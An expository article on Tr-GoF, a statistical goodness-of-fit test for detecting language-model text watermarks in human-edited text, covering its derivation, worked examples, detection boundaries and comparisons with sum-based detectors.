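# Tr-GoF: a goodness-of-fit test for detecting language-model watermarks in edited text

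## How watermarked text is detected and what editing does to it

Tr-GoF (truncated goodness-of-fit test) is a statistical test of whether a language model wrote at least part of a text. It applies to models whose output carries a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers cannot notice but anyone with the secret key can check. Xiang Li, Huiyuan Wang, Qi Long and Weijie Su of the University of Pennsylvania devised it with Feng Ruan of Northwestern University. They posted a preprint in November 2024, and the Journal of the Royal Statistical Society, Series B, published the paper in September 2025.

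Tr-GoF is designed to detect watermarks in text that people have edited by cutting, rewording or adding to a model's output. Each change weakens the watermark. Earlier work on watermark detection mostly assumed that a text came entirely from a machine or entirely from a person. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust detection of watermarks for large language models under human edits*, treat edited text as a mixture of watermarked and unwatermarked tokens and look for a test that still works when few tokens are watermarked.

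Several large providers now watermark text. Claude's output carries a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). In October, OpenAI began using a system named textGrain to mark ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible EU users, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (2026).

### Tokens, randomness and the secret key

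A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Hello, world!", which may be split into four tokens. OPT-1.3B, a small open model common in watermark experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens. At each position t, the model computes a next-token distribution P_t, which gives every token w in the vocabulary a probability P_w. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities.

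Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens before the model draws one. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the most likely token, while a high one makes the probabilities more even. Δ (delta), which is one minus the probability of the most likely token, measures how much choice remains. It is close to zero after "Once upon a", where the next token is almost certainly "time", and close to one where many continuations are about equally likely.

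Li and colleagues designed Tr-GoF for a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but replaces the ordinary random number generator with a hash function. A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns any input into random-looking numbers, and even slightly different inputs produce unrelated numbers. Here the input is the previous m tokens and a secret key. The same input always produces the same numbers, so a verifier who has the key can recompute them from the text, without the model or the prompt. The verifier cannot recompute the probabilities P_t, which depend on both, and much of the difficulty in designing a good detector comes from not knowing them.

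### The Gumbel-max watermark

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed this scheme in 2022, and OpenAI implemented it internally. At every position the hash supplies a number U_w between 0 and 1 for each token w in the vocabulary. These numbers behave like independent draws from the uniform distribution. The rule is to choose the token for which

log U_w / P_w

is largest.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "river" with probability 0.7 and "stream" with probability 0.3, and the hash gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.9. Then "river" scores (log 0.5) / 0.7 = −0.99 and "stream" scores (log 0.9) / 0.3 = −0.35, so the model writes "stream", the less likely word, because its hash number was high. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the same hash numbers would give scores of −0.70 and −10.5, and the model would write "river". When the model is nearly certain of the next token, the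 hash has almost no effect on which token it writes.

On average, this rule does not distort the model's choices. If U is uniform, −log U follows the exponential distribution with rate 1, the standard model of a random waiting time. Dividing by P_w turns it into a waiting time with rate P_w, so picking the largest log U_w / P_w is the same as picking the token whose waiting time ends first. When exponential waiting times are independent, the probability that a given one ends first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates here are the model's probabilities, which sum to one, so token w is chosen with probability exactly P_w, and "stream" still turns up 30% of the time over many contexts.

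To check a text, the verifier recomputes the hidden numbers at each position and keeps the one that belongs to the token that appears there. This number is the pivotal statistic, Y. Someone writing without the key chooses words independently of the hidden numbers, so Y is uniform between 0 and 1 regardless of the topic or how predictable the prose is. Y is called "pivotal" because, without a watermark, its distribution does not depend on the unknown P_t.

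In watermarked text, Y tends towards 1 because the watermark favours tokens with high numbers. The tendency is stronger when the model had more choice. If the chosen token had probability p, the chance that Y falls below a value r is r^(1/p), and the average of Y is 1/(1+p). Y averages 0.91 with ten equally likely candidates, 0.67 with two, and 0.507 with the 0.99 to 0.01 split, barely above the 0.5 average for unwatermarked text. Each token's Y can also be converted to a p-value, the chance that an unwatermarked token would give a Y at least as large. For this watermark the p-value is 1 − Y.

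### Detection by adding up scores

Detection is a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the text carries no watermark, in which case every Y is uniform. A Type I error is flagging unwatermarked text, and a Type II error is missing watermarked text. The power of a test is one minus its Type II error rate. Falsely accusing someone, such as a student who wrote their own essay, is usually the worse mistake, so the standard practice is to fix the Type I error rate at a low level, such as 1%, and then maximize power.

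If the verifier knew P_t at every position, the best test would be the likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the observed Y values are with and without a watermark. Without P_t, most detectors apply one fixed score function h to every Y, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. Three such score functions recur in work on Gumbel-max watermarks.

Aaronson's test sums −log(1−Y) over the tokens. On unwatermarked text each term averages 1, so 100 tokens give a total of around 100, and a threshold near 125 keeps the Type I error at 1%. On watermarked text, if the model had two equally likely tokens to choose from at every position, each term would average 1.5 and the total would be about 150, well above the threshold.

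The log score, log Y, is at most zero and is sensitive mainly to the lack of small Y values in watermarked text.

In their 2024 framework, later published in the Annals of Statistics, Li and colleagues derived a third score by a worst-case argument. Assume that the model never gives any token a probability above 1 − Δ. Among all next-token distributions that satisfy this, find the one that makes the watermark hardest to detect (the "least favourable" one), and use the score that is best against it. For Δ below one half, that distribution has just two tokens, with probabilities 1 − Δ and Δ, and the score is

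log( Y^(Δ/(1−Δ)) + Y^((1−Δ)/Δ) ).

The values below (author's calculation) show how differently the three treat the same token.

| Score | Y = 0.1 | Y = 0.5 | Y = 0.9 | Y = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, −log(1−Y) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Log, log Y | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Least-favourable, Δ = 0.1 | −0.26 | −0.07 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

Aaronson's score grows without limit as Y approaches 1, so a few very high values can dominate the total. The least-favourable score is nearly flat over the lower half of the range, then rises near the top to a maximum of log 2, about 0.69. The 2024 framework measures how fast the Type II error shrinks in the worst case as the text gets longer. By that measure, Aaronson's rule is rather inefficient and the least-favourable score is the best of all sum-based scores. However, using the least-favourable score requires guessing Δ. Setting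 Δ to 0.1 assumes that no token ever has a probability above 90%, which is false whenever ordinary prose contains a stock phrase. The derivation also assumes that nobody has edited the text.

Adding up is just as central to the other well-known scheme, the green-list watermark from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). A hash of the previous token splits the vocabulary pseudorandomly into a "green" part, with a share γ of the tokens, and a "red" part. Before each draw, the software adds a constant to the model's raw score for every green token, which makes green tokens more likely. This has little effect when one token is overwhelmingly probable and a larger effect when several are about equally likely. Unlike Gumbel-max, this scheme alters the model's probabilities.

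The detector counts the green tokens in a text of T tokens and computes

z = (number of green tokens − γT) / √(T γ(1 − γ)),

which measures how many standard deviations the count lies above what chance would give. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which happens to unwatermarked text about three times in 100,000. In their opening example γ is 0.25 and the watermarked passage has 36 tokens, so chance would give nine green ones. There were 28, an excess with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The count is a sum-based detector of the simplest sort, with a score of one for green and zero for red.

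### What an edit does

Suppose someone replaces one token in a text that has a Gumbel-max watermark. The new token was not chosen using the hidden numbers, so its Y is a uniform random number. The replacement also affects the next m tokens, because the hidden numbers for each token come from a hash of the m tokens before it. Changing one of those inputs makes the hash produce unrelated numbers, so the verifier recomputes numbers that were not used to choose these tokens. Their Y values become uniform too, even though the tokens themselves are unchanged. One substitution can therefore make up to m + 1 positions look like human writing.

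Insertions and deletions have much the same effect. An inserted token carries no signal and breaks the hashes of the m tokens after it, and a deletion breaks the hashes of the m tokens after the gap. Once m original tokens appear in a row, the verifier recovers the right numbers for the next original token and the signal resumes. The verifier doesn't need to know where in the original output the passage came from.

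A short window limits this spill-over. The original green-list scheme hashes only one token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text in which every token is green and half the vocabulary is green at each step. An attacker who knows the whole scheme and changes 200 tokens can turn at most 400 red, which still leaves z at about 6.3, far above the threshold. An editor who does not know the lists would turn only about 200 red. The drawback of a short window is that the second word in a given pair always has the same color, so a human text that repeats a phrase such as "Barack Obama" many times can contain many green tokens by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend using a longer window or counting each repeated phrase only once, and *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a general form of the scheme with a window of any length. Watermarks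 in commercial use face the same trade-off. In SynthID-Text, the choice of token also depends on a run of preceding tokens, as Desyatirikov explains in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists heavy editing, paraphrase and translation among the reasons a mark may escape detection.

Li and colleagues turn this picture into a statistical model. Under the null hypothesis every Y is uniform, as before. Under the alternative, each Y comes from the watermarked distribution with probability ε and from the uniform distribution otherwise:

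Y_t ~ (1 − ε) · uniform + ε · watermarked distribution for P_t.

The intact fraction, ε, is the share of tokens whose signal survives editing. When ε = 1, the text is unedited, which is the older detection problem. The verifier knows neither ε nor which positions survived. The same statistical model also covers text first written by a person. If someone asks a language model to fix only the grammar of an essay, only the corrections can carry the watermark, so ε is small from the start.

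The fraction of watermark signals that survive editing can be much smaller than the fraction of tokens left unchanged. The Tr-GoF experiments use a window of m = 5, so a position keeps its signal only if its own token and the five before it are all unchanged. If each token is independently replaced with probability f, this happens with probability (1 − f)^6. About 74% of the signals then survive when f is 5%, 53% when it is 10%, and 26% when it is 20% (author's calculation).

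In the earlier example of 100 tokens chosen between equally likely pairs, the expected total of Aaronson's scores falls from 150 to about 137 when 5% of the tokens are replaced, and to about 113 when 20% are. The threshold was 125, so the text with 20% replaced would usually pass as unwatermarked, though a longer text, or one with more choice at each step, could withstand more editing. A total mixes the surviving signals with noise from all the positions that editing has spoiled. Li and colleagues prove that, when signals are few and weak, this makes sum-based detectors miss watermarks that other tests can find.

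The mixture model's main simplification is to assume that editing affects each position independently and with the same probability. Real edits come in clusters, as when someone rewrites the second paragraph and leaves the third as it was. If 80 tokens in a 400-token text are replaced one by one at random, about a quarter of the signals survive. If the 80 tokens form a single block, only those positions and the five after them are damaged, so 79% of the signals survive (author's calculation). A figure such as "20% edited" is therefore a poor guide to ε unless one also knows where the edits fell.

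Even scattered edits spoil the watermark signal at several positions in a row, so a position is more likely to be spoiled if its neighbour is. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for this, and suggest that a detector could gain power by using the positions of the signals.

The model also does not describe an editor who has the key and targets the tokens with the highest Y. Such edits remove the strongest evidence first, so the remaining values are no longer a random sample of the watermarked values.

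These simplifications affect how often a detector misses watermarked text, but not how often it wrongly flags human writing, because the null hypothesis involves no edits. A verifier can set the threshold for a 1% Type I error without knowing how people edit, as long as the hash numbers behave like random ones and the detector counts repeated phrases only once.

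## How the test works, step by step

In unwatermarked text, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% of them fall below 0.05 and about 30% below 0.3. If a watermark survives the editing, more of the p-values are small. Tr-GoF finds the cutoff below which the excess of p-values is hardest to explain by chance, and flags the text as watermarked if that excess is large enough.

### From text to verdict

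The verifier starts with the text, the secret key and the hash function, and proceeds as follows.

1. Split the text into n tokens, recompute the pseudorandom numbers, and turn each token's Y into its p-value, 1 − Y.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. At each p-value, compare two shares: the share of all p-values that are no larger than it, and the share expected without a watermark. For the t-th smallest, the share found is t/n and the share expected is the p-value itself.
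4. Take the largest discrepancy, multiply it by n, and flag the text if the result reaches a threshold.

Step 3 needs to check only the p-values. Between two neighbouring p-values, the share found stays the same while the share expected grows, so the excess is always greatest at a p-value.

Li and colleagues' algorithm classifies text that stays below the threshold as human-written. That conclusion is too strong, because text from a model without a watermark would also stay below the threshold, as would watermarked text after enough editing.

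### Measuring the discrepancy

Call the share found u and the share expected v. The discrepancy between them is

K_s(u, v) = [1 − u^s · v^(1−s) − (1−u)^s · (1−v)^(1−s)] / (s(1−s)).

K_s is zero when u and v are equal and grows as they move apart. The number s is a setting that the verifier chooses. At s = 0 and s = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so its limit takes over. For s = 1 the limit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

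K_1(u, v) = u log(u/v) + (1−u) log((1−u)/(1−v)).

For s = 2 the formula simplifies to

K_2(u, v) = (u − v)² / (2v(1 − v)).

The denominator is small when v is near zero, so K_2 gives more weight to an excess among the small p-values. Finding 5% where one expects 1% gives a K_2 about 25 times as large as finding 54% where one expects 50%, although both gaps are four percentage points. This suits watermark detection because the watermark's effect appears mainly in the small p-values.

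The family of tests comes from Jager and Wellner (2007), in *Goodness-of-fit tests via phi-divergences*. Their version has no truncation, and their theory covers independent draws from a single distribution. Watermarked text does not fit that description because the next-token distribution changes from one position to the next.

### A ten-token example

Suppose a text of ten tokens gives the p-values below. The last column is n times K_2, with n = 10 (author's calculation).

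| Rank t | p-value (share expected) | Share found, t/n | nK_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.4 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 0.77 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0 (by definition) |

The maximum is about 10.3, at the fifth value. Half of the p-values are 0.09 or less, while only about one in ten would be that low by chance. Aaronson's sum for the same text is about 19.2, compared with an expected 10 without a watermark. The five unremarkable tokens at the bottom of the table are included in that sum, but they affect the maximum only by adding to the total number of tokens.

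With s = 2, Tr-GoF is equivalent to Higher Criticism, a test that David Donoho and Jiashun Jin published in 2004 for finding a few weak signals among much noise. Higher Criticism takes the largest value of

√n · (t/n − p) / √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the t-th smallest p-value. This is a z-score like the one for green tokens, applied to the number of p-values up to p. Squaring it and halving the result gives nK_2, so both tests flag the same texts if they use the same truncation and matching thresholds. In the example the largest z-score is about 4.5.

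### What s changes

The choice of s determines how much a single extreme token can contribute. The next table compares the contribution of the smallest p-value in the ten-token text above with that in another ten-token text, where the smallest p-value is 0.0005 (author's calculation).

| s | Maximum for the text above | One p-value of 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 7.3 | 17 |
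| 2 | 10.3 | 99 |

Each s has its own threshold, so the numbers can be compared only within a row. With s = 1, one very small p-value counts for less than a cluster of five fairly small ones. With s = 2, it counts for nearly ten times as much as the cluster. Li and colleagues use s = 1, 1.5 and 2 in their experiments on language models, and the best value varies with the temperature.

### The two truncations

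Li and colleagues made two changes to Jager and Wellner's statistic. One is to count only an excess of small p-values. Wherever the observed share of small p-values is no higher than the expected share, the discrepancy is set to zero. A Gumbel-max watermark makes p-values smaller, so a shortage of small ones is no evidence for it. This change also makes Higher Criticism an exact special case of the statistic and simplifies the proofs.

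The other change is to leave out the very smallest p-values, because a single freak value can dominate the statistic. In unwatermarked text of ten tokens, a p-value of 0.0005 or less turns up about once in 200 texts, and each time it pushes the untruncated statistic to 99 or more. Li and colleagues prove that this is a general problem for s = 2. If S is the untruncated maximum of K_2 and the text has no watermark, then for large z

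P(nS ≥ z) ≥ 1/(2z).

This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve. To cut false alarms from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the verifier would have to raise the threshold from roughly 50 to roughly 500, and many watermarked texts would no longer reach it.

To fix this, the search ignores p-values below a cut-off, which Li and colleagues mostly set to 1/n or 0.001. In the experiments with random edits, they tried 0, 0.001 and 1/n and kept the value that worked best. A verifier checking an unknown text could not choose the cut-off in the same way.

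As printed, the algorithm starts its search at the largest p-value that does not exceed the cut-off. With a cut-off of 1/n, which is 0.1 in the ten-token example, the search starts at 0.09, so it skips the four smaller values and the maximum stays at 10.3. But if the freak value is the only one below the cut-off, the search starts there and the maximum is still 99. When one p-value is that small, the chance that all the others exceed 1/n is a little over a third (author's calculation).

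The paper's simulations suggest that the software follows a stricter rule and skips every p-value below the cut-off. For 10,000 unwatermarked tokens, the largest Higher Criticism value in 1,000 runs was typically about 4 with the cut-off and could exceed 15 without it. Under the printed rule, one or two runs in every 1,000 should still have exceeded 15 (author's calculation). The stricter rule would remove the fifth value in the ten-token example and leave a maximum of only 1.4. It has much less effect in a 400-token text, because the cut-off is 0.0025 and on average only one p-value falls below it by chance.

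### Setting the threshold

The theoretical rule is to flag the text if the statistic is at least (1 + δ) log log n, where δ is any small positive number. Under this rule, the false alarm rate approaches zero as the text grows, but the rule is of little use at ordinary lengths because the statistic approaches its limiting behaviour extremely slowly. For 10,000 tokens, log log n is 2.2, which corresponds to a Higher Criticism value of 2.1. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, unwatermarked text of that length usually scored around 2, so with a small δ the rule would flag a large share of human writing.

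The researchers find the threshold by simulation. For a text of n tokens, they draw n random numbers between 0 and 1, treat them as the Y values of an unwatermarked text, and compute the statistic. They do this 10,000 times and set the threshold at the value that only 1% of the results exceed. To reduce randomness, they repeat the procedure ten times and average the thresholds. The simulation doesn't use a language model, so a verifier can run it once for each combination of text length, s and cut-off.

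For ten tokens, log log n is only 0.83, while the 1% threshold under the printed rule is about 23 (author's calculation). The example text scores 10.3, so the test does not flag it. About 3% of unwatermarked ten-token texts would score at least as high. Aaronson's sum for the example is 19.2, just above its 1% threshold of 18.8. The example shows how the statistic works, but ten tokens are far too few to show any advantage over adding up scores.

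### What the test needs, and where it adds nothing

The verifier needs to know the key, the hash function and how the model splits text into tokens. Splitting a finished text again does not always reproduce the original tokens, which can weaken the signal. The verifier does not need to know the prompt, the model's probabilities, or how much the text was edited or where.

The test also needs a pivotal statistic whose distribution in unwatermarked text is known. For Gumbel-max that distribution is uniform, but any continuous distribution works if the verifier can compute it. In *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, He, Shang and colleagues (2025) apply Tr-GoF to two watermarks with non-uniform statistics. One is the inverse transform watermark, which selects each token with a pseudorandom number and a shuffled vocabulary. In unwatermarked text, its statistic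 falls below r with probability r². The other is SynthID, whose statistic behaves like the average of several uniform numbers. In each case the p-value is the probability that unwatermarked text would give a statistic at least as large as the one observed, and the later steps stay the same.

The green-list watermark also has a known distribution, but Tr-GoF doesn't improve on the existing test for it. Each token's statistic is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, every green token has a p-value of γ and every red token has a p-value of 1. Tr-GoF can therefore compare the observed and expected shares of p-values only at γ, where the observed share is the share of green tokens. With s = 2, the test statistic nK_2 equals half the square of the z-score that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use, as long as there are more green tokens than expected. Their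 rule of flagging a text when z exceeds 4 is the same as flagging it when nK_2 exceeds 8. Other values of s change the statistic's scale but not how it orders green counts, so the test is always a threshold on the green count.

Tr-GoF's advantage comes from choosing among many possible comparison points, and the green-list scheme's statistic takes only two values, which leaves no choice. For this reason, He and colleagues left the scheme out of their experiments. Li and colleagues ran no experiment on it either and left it for future work.

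### Estimating how much watermarked text remains

The test gives only a yes-or-no verdict. Its score doesn't show how much of the model's output is left, because a short text full of strong signals and a long text with a small watermarked share can both score high. A teacher or an editor may care more about that amount than about the verdict.

*Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives three ways to estimate the intact fraction ε. The simplest counts very small Y values, which watermarked tokens rarely produce when the model has a real choice of token. Among 400 unwatermarked tokens, about 40 should have a Y below 0.1. If a 400-token text has only 24, the estimate of ε is 1 − 24/40, or 40%.

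This estimate is too low when one next token was much more likely than the others. If every next-token distribution is split 0.99 to 0.01, a watermarked Y falls below 0.1 about 9.7% of the time, almost as often as an unwatermarked one. The estimate for a completely watermarked text of this kind would be about 3% (author's calculation).

The refined estimator corrects for this by using fully watermarked reference text. The verifier generates this text with a comparable open model and counts its small Y values. The verifier then divides the shortage of small Y values in the suspect text by the shortage in the reference text to get the new estimate. The optimal estimator also uses reference text but draws on every Y, with weights chosen to minimize random error. The best weights depend on ε, so the verifier looks for a value of ε that, when used to set the weights, produces an estimate equal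 to itself.

In a simulation with a million Y values per estimate, the average errors were 2.1 percentage points for the simplest estimator, 0.23 for the refined one and 0.11 for the optimal one. For text from OPT-1.3B at temperature 1, they were 6.5, 0.6 and 0.4 points. At temperature 0.7, the optimal estimator's error rose to 3.9 points. After random deletions at temperature 1, the simplest estimator was more accurate than the optimal one, with an error of 3.8 points compared with 6.6.

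Estimates from a single essay are much less precise. Li, Wen and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the error of any estimator that uses only the Y values. For 400 tokens, each chosen between two equally likely candidates, the limit is about 6 percentage points (author's calculation). The refined and optimal estimators also depend on how closely the reference text matches the unknown model and prompt.

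All three estimate the share of surviving signals, which can be much smaller than the share of tokens that the model wrote. Inferring authorship from these estimates therefore requires an assumption about how the edits cluster.

For the green-list watermark, the share of tokens that carry the watermark cannot be estimated from the green count alone. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 60% of a text's tokens are green. It could be that 20% of the tokens carry the watermark and all of those are green, or that 50% carry it and 70% of those are green. Both cases give the same distribution of green and red tokens, so they cannot be distinguished however long the text is.

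## What is proved about the test and about sums of scores

Li and colleagues prove results about whether a test can detect the watermark at all as texts get longer and the signal gets weaker, and about how fast the Type II error falls when the signal's strength stays the same. In both settings they compare Tr-GoF with sum-based detectors and with the best test that uses only the Y values.

### A sequence of ever harder texts

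If the signal stays equally strong, almost any sensible test succeeds once the text is long enough. Li and colleagues therefore make the problem harder as the text grows, to tell good tests from poor ones. In a text of n tokens, the intact fraction ε shrinks like n^(−p) and Δ shrinks like n^(−q), up to constant factors. A larger p means fewer signals survive editing, and a larger q means the text is more predictable.

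The numbers p and q describe how ε and Δ shrink over a sequence of problems with longer and longer texts, so nobody can work them out from a single text. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, a text of 10,000 tokens has an ε of about 16% and a Δ of 1%, while a text of 100 million tokens has an ε of 2.5% and a Δ of 0.01%.

The theorems concern the sum of the Type I and Type II error rates. For a successful test, this sum tends to zero as n grows, whereas flagging texts at random gives a sum of one.

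- If p is above 1/2, no test based on the Y values works, however much choice the model had.
- If q + 2p is above 1, no such test works either.
- If q + 2p is below 1, the likelihood ratio test works, but it requires ε and every next-token distribution.
- Tr-GoF also works whenever q + 2p is below 1, and it requires neither. This holds for any s from −1 to 2 and a cut-off of 1/n or less.
- A sum-based detector with a fixed score works if q + p is below 1/2 and fails if it is above 1/2.

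The line q + 2p = 1 is the detection boundary. A score is "fixed" if it rises with Y and does not depend on ε or Δ. The result covers Aaronson's score, the log score and the least-favourable score with a guessed Δ.

The limit at p = 1/2 corresponds to about √n surviving signals, or 100 in a text of 10,000 tokens. Counts in a text of n tokens vary by about this much by chance. A few signals could still be detectable if each were strong enough, but the size of the vocabulary limits their strength. No value of Y is more than |W| times as likely with the watermark as without it, where |W| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

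The table gives some examples, with ε and Δ for a text of 10,000 tokens.

| p | q | ε | Δ | Tr-GoF works | Fixed-score sum works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 16% | 16% | yes | yes |
| 0.4 | 0 | 2.5% | constant | yes | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 16% | 1% | yes | no |
| 0 | 0.7 | 100% | 0.16% | yes | no |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 6.3% | 1% | no | no |

On a graph with p along the bottom and q up the side, Tr-GoF works inside a triangle that reaches p = 1/2 and q = 1. Sums work inside a triangle with half the area, which reaches p = 1/2 and q = 1/2. The two boundaries meet at q = 0, so a sum tolerates as much editing as Tr-GoF does if the model's choices stay equally varied as the text grows. Tr-GoF has a proved advantage only when the text becomes more predictable as it grows, and it has that advantage even in unedited text (p = 0), where sums fail once q passes 1/2.

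### Why a fixed score falls behind

In the text of 10,000 tokens with p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, about 1,600 positions keep their signal. At 99% of these, the model writes the most likely token, whose Y is almost uniform. At the other 1%, about 16 positions, it writes an unlikely token, which happens only when that token's hash number is very close to 1. Nearly all the evidence comes from the small p-values at these 16 or so positions.

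A fixed score adds up 10,000 terms. The 16 tokens raise the total by something like 16 units, while chance makes it vary by about √10,000 = 100. The shift is 0.16 standard deviations, or in general

nεΔ / √n = √n · ε · Δ.

Now count only the p-values below Δ, which is 0.01. Unwatermarked text has about 100 of them, and chance makes that number vary by only about 10. The same 16 tokens now produce a shift of 1.6 standard deviations, or in general

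nεΔ / √(nΔ) = √n · ε · √Δ.

The first expression scales like n^(1/2 − p − q), which grows with n when p + q is below 1/2. The second scales like n^(1/2 − p − q/2), which grows when 2p + q is below 1. These thresholds are the two boundaries in the theorems.

Counting the p-values below 0.01 also sums scores, giving one point to each such token. A verifier who knew Δ could reach the optimal boundary with such a count. The usual detectors fall short because they fix the score before Δ is known. Tr-GoF in effect uses every p-value as a cutoff, counts the p-values below it, and keeps the most surprising count. The largest of many counts is higher by chance than any single count, but in unwatermarked text this maximum grows very slowly, like √(2 log log n) standard deviations.

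Measuring each excess against its own noise is essential. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a classic goodness-of-fit test, also compares the whole distribution of p-values with the expected one, but it uses the largest gap without scaling it by its noise. That gap is of order εΔ and the test's threshold is of order 1/√n, so its boundary is p + q = 1/2, the same as for a sum of scores (author's calculation).

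### What the scaling leaves out

The figures 0.16 and 1.6 ignore constant factors, which matter at realistic lengths. The next table gives the actual shifts, in standard deviations, if the model always chooses between two tokens with probabilities 1 − Δ and Δ (author's calculation).

| Test | 10,000 tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log scores | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Sum of Aaronson's scores | 0.77 | 0.24 |
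| Count of p-values below Δ | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Likelihood ratio test | 1.1 | 1.8 |

With a Type I error of 1%, a test based on a single count detects half of the watermarked texts when the watermark shifts that count by about 2.3 standard deviations. Tr-GoF requires a somewhat larger shift because it takes a maximum. Although q + 2p is 0.9 and the theorem guarantees eventual success, none of these tests would be reliable even at 100 million tokens, because the shift grows only like n^0.05 this close to the boundary.

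Aaronson's score does better than the rough figure of 0.16 because it gives very small p-values very high scores. Its average rises by about Δ log(1/Δ), while the average of the log score rises by about Δ. The extra factor of log(1/Δ) does not move the boundary, but it narrows the gap at ordinary text lengths.

Vocabulary size matters even more. Suppose 999 tokens share the remaining 1% equally. The 16 informative p-values then average about 0.00001, whereas unwatermarked text of this length has only one p-value below 0.0001 on average. Sixteen extra p-values this small are unmistakable, but the sum of Aaronson's scores rises by only 1.9 standard deviations (author's calculation).

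The theorems treat the vocabulary size as fixed and absorb it into the constants, so they give the same boundary in both cases. One step in the proof assumes n is large enough that ε times the vocabulary size is below one. For OPT-1.3B's 50,272 tokens and p = 0.2, this requires a text of about 3 × 10²³ tokens (author's calculation). The pattern may appear in much shorter texts, but the theorem does not establish how long a text a verifier needs.

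### Simulations of the boundaries

Li and colleagues checked both boundaries with simulated Y values. They drew n uniform numbers, replaced a share ε of them with watermarked values, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. The vocabulary had five tokens, four of which shared the probability Δ equally.

With q fixed at 0.4, the total error of Tr-GoF rose from near zero to near one around p = 0.3, as the theorem predicts. The rise became sharper as n increased from 100 to 1,000 and then 10,000. At 10,000 tokens, the researchers also tested a 20-by-20 grid of p and q values. The edge of the low-error region roughly followed q + 2p = 1 for Tr-GoF at all five values of s, from 0 to 2, and q + p = 1/2 for four sum-based detectors.

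For each setting, the simulations used the threshold that gave the lowest total error, which a verifier could not identify for an unknown text. The simulated edits also followed the mixture model exactly, so the simulations test the mathematics but not whether the model describes real editing.

In a separate simulation with 10,000 tokens, Higher Criticism had a power of 96.5% at p = 0.2 and q = 0.5. This is much higher than the two-token shifts above would allow, probably because the simulation used a larger vocabulary. At p = q = 0.5, where the theorem rules out detection in the long run, the power was 8.7%.

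### Watermarks for which a sum is enough

The gap between Tr-GoF and sums depends on the watermark. Xie, Li and colleagues study a version of the green-list scheme that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average in *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024). They find that Higher Criticism reaches the optimal boundary for this scheme too, while the sum test again works only up to p + q = 1/2.

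OpenAI's textGrain, by contrast, leaves some of the choice of token to ordinary randomness, so the key has less influence. At each position it also picks a random column from a table of hash numbers. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that when the number of columns is fixed, as it is by default, no test of the token scores can detect the watermark if p + q exceeds 1/2. The sum of scores proposed with textGrain already works up to that limit, so a more elaborate test cannot extend the range of detectable problems.

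A sum works here because the signal is spread widely enough for any fixed increasing score to detect it. If the number of columns grows with the text and the key keeps a strong influence, the signal can concentrate among the highest scores, and the sum then misses watermarks that other tests can detect.

### How fast the errors fall

When ε and Δ stay constant, p and q are both zero, and Tr-GoF and the sums all succeed given enough text. Li and colleagues therefore compare how quickly their errors fall, using the worst-case measure from their 2024 framework. With the Type I error fixed, the Type II error falls roughly like e^(−Rn), and R is the test's efficiency.

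For Δ below one half, the worst case is again a choice between two tokens with probabilities 1 − Δ and Δ. The highest efficiency that any test of the Y values can have is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the edited distribution from the uniform one:

R* = −∫₀¹ log[ 1 − ε + ε( y^(Δ/(1−Δ)) + y^((1−Δ)/Δ) ) ] dy.

With Δ = 0.1, R* is about 0.029 for unedited text and 0.0077 when half the signals survive. The worst-case Type II error then falls tenfold with every 80 additional tokens of unedited text, or every 300 when half the signals survive (author's calculation).

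Li and colleagues prove that Tr-GoF reaches R* for every ε and Δ without knowing either. The least-favourable score reaches R* only if the text is unedited and the verifier has guessed Δ correctly. For edited text, the best score is the logarithm inside the integral, which the verifier can compute only by knowing both ε and Δ. The ranking of the other scores also depends on Δ. Li and colleagues showed in their 2024 framework that Aaronson's score is more efficient than the log score on unedited text when Δ is between 0.001 and about 0.178, and less efficient when Δ is larger.

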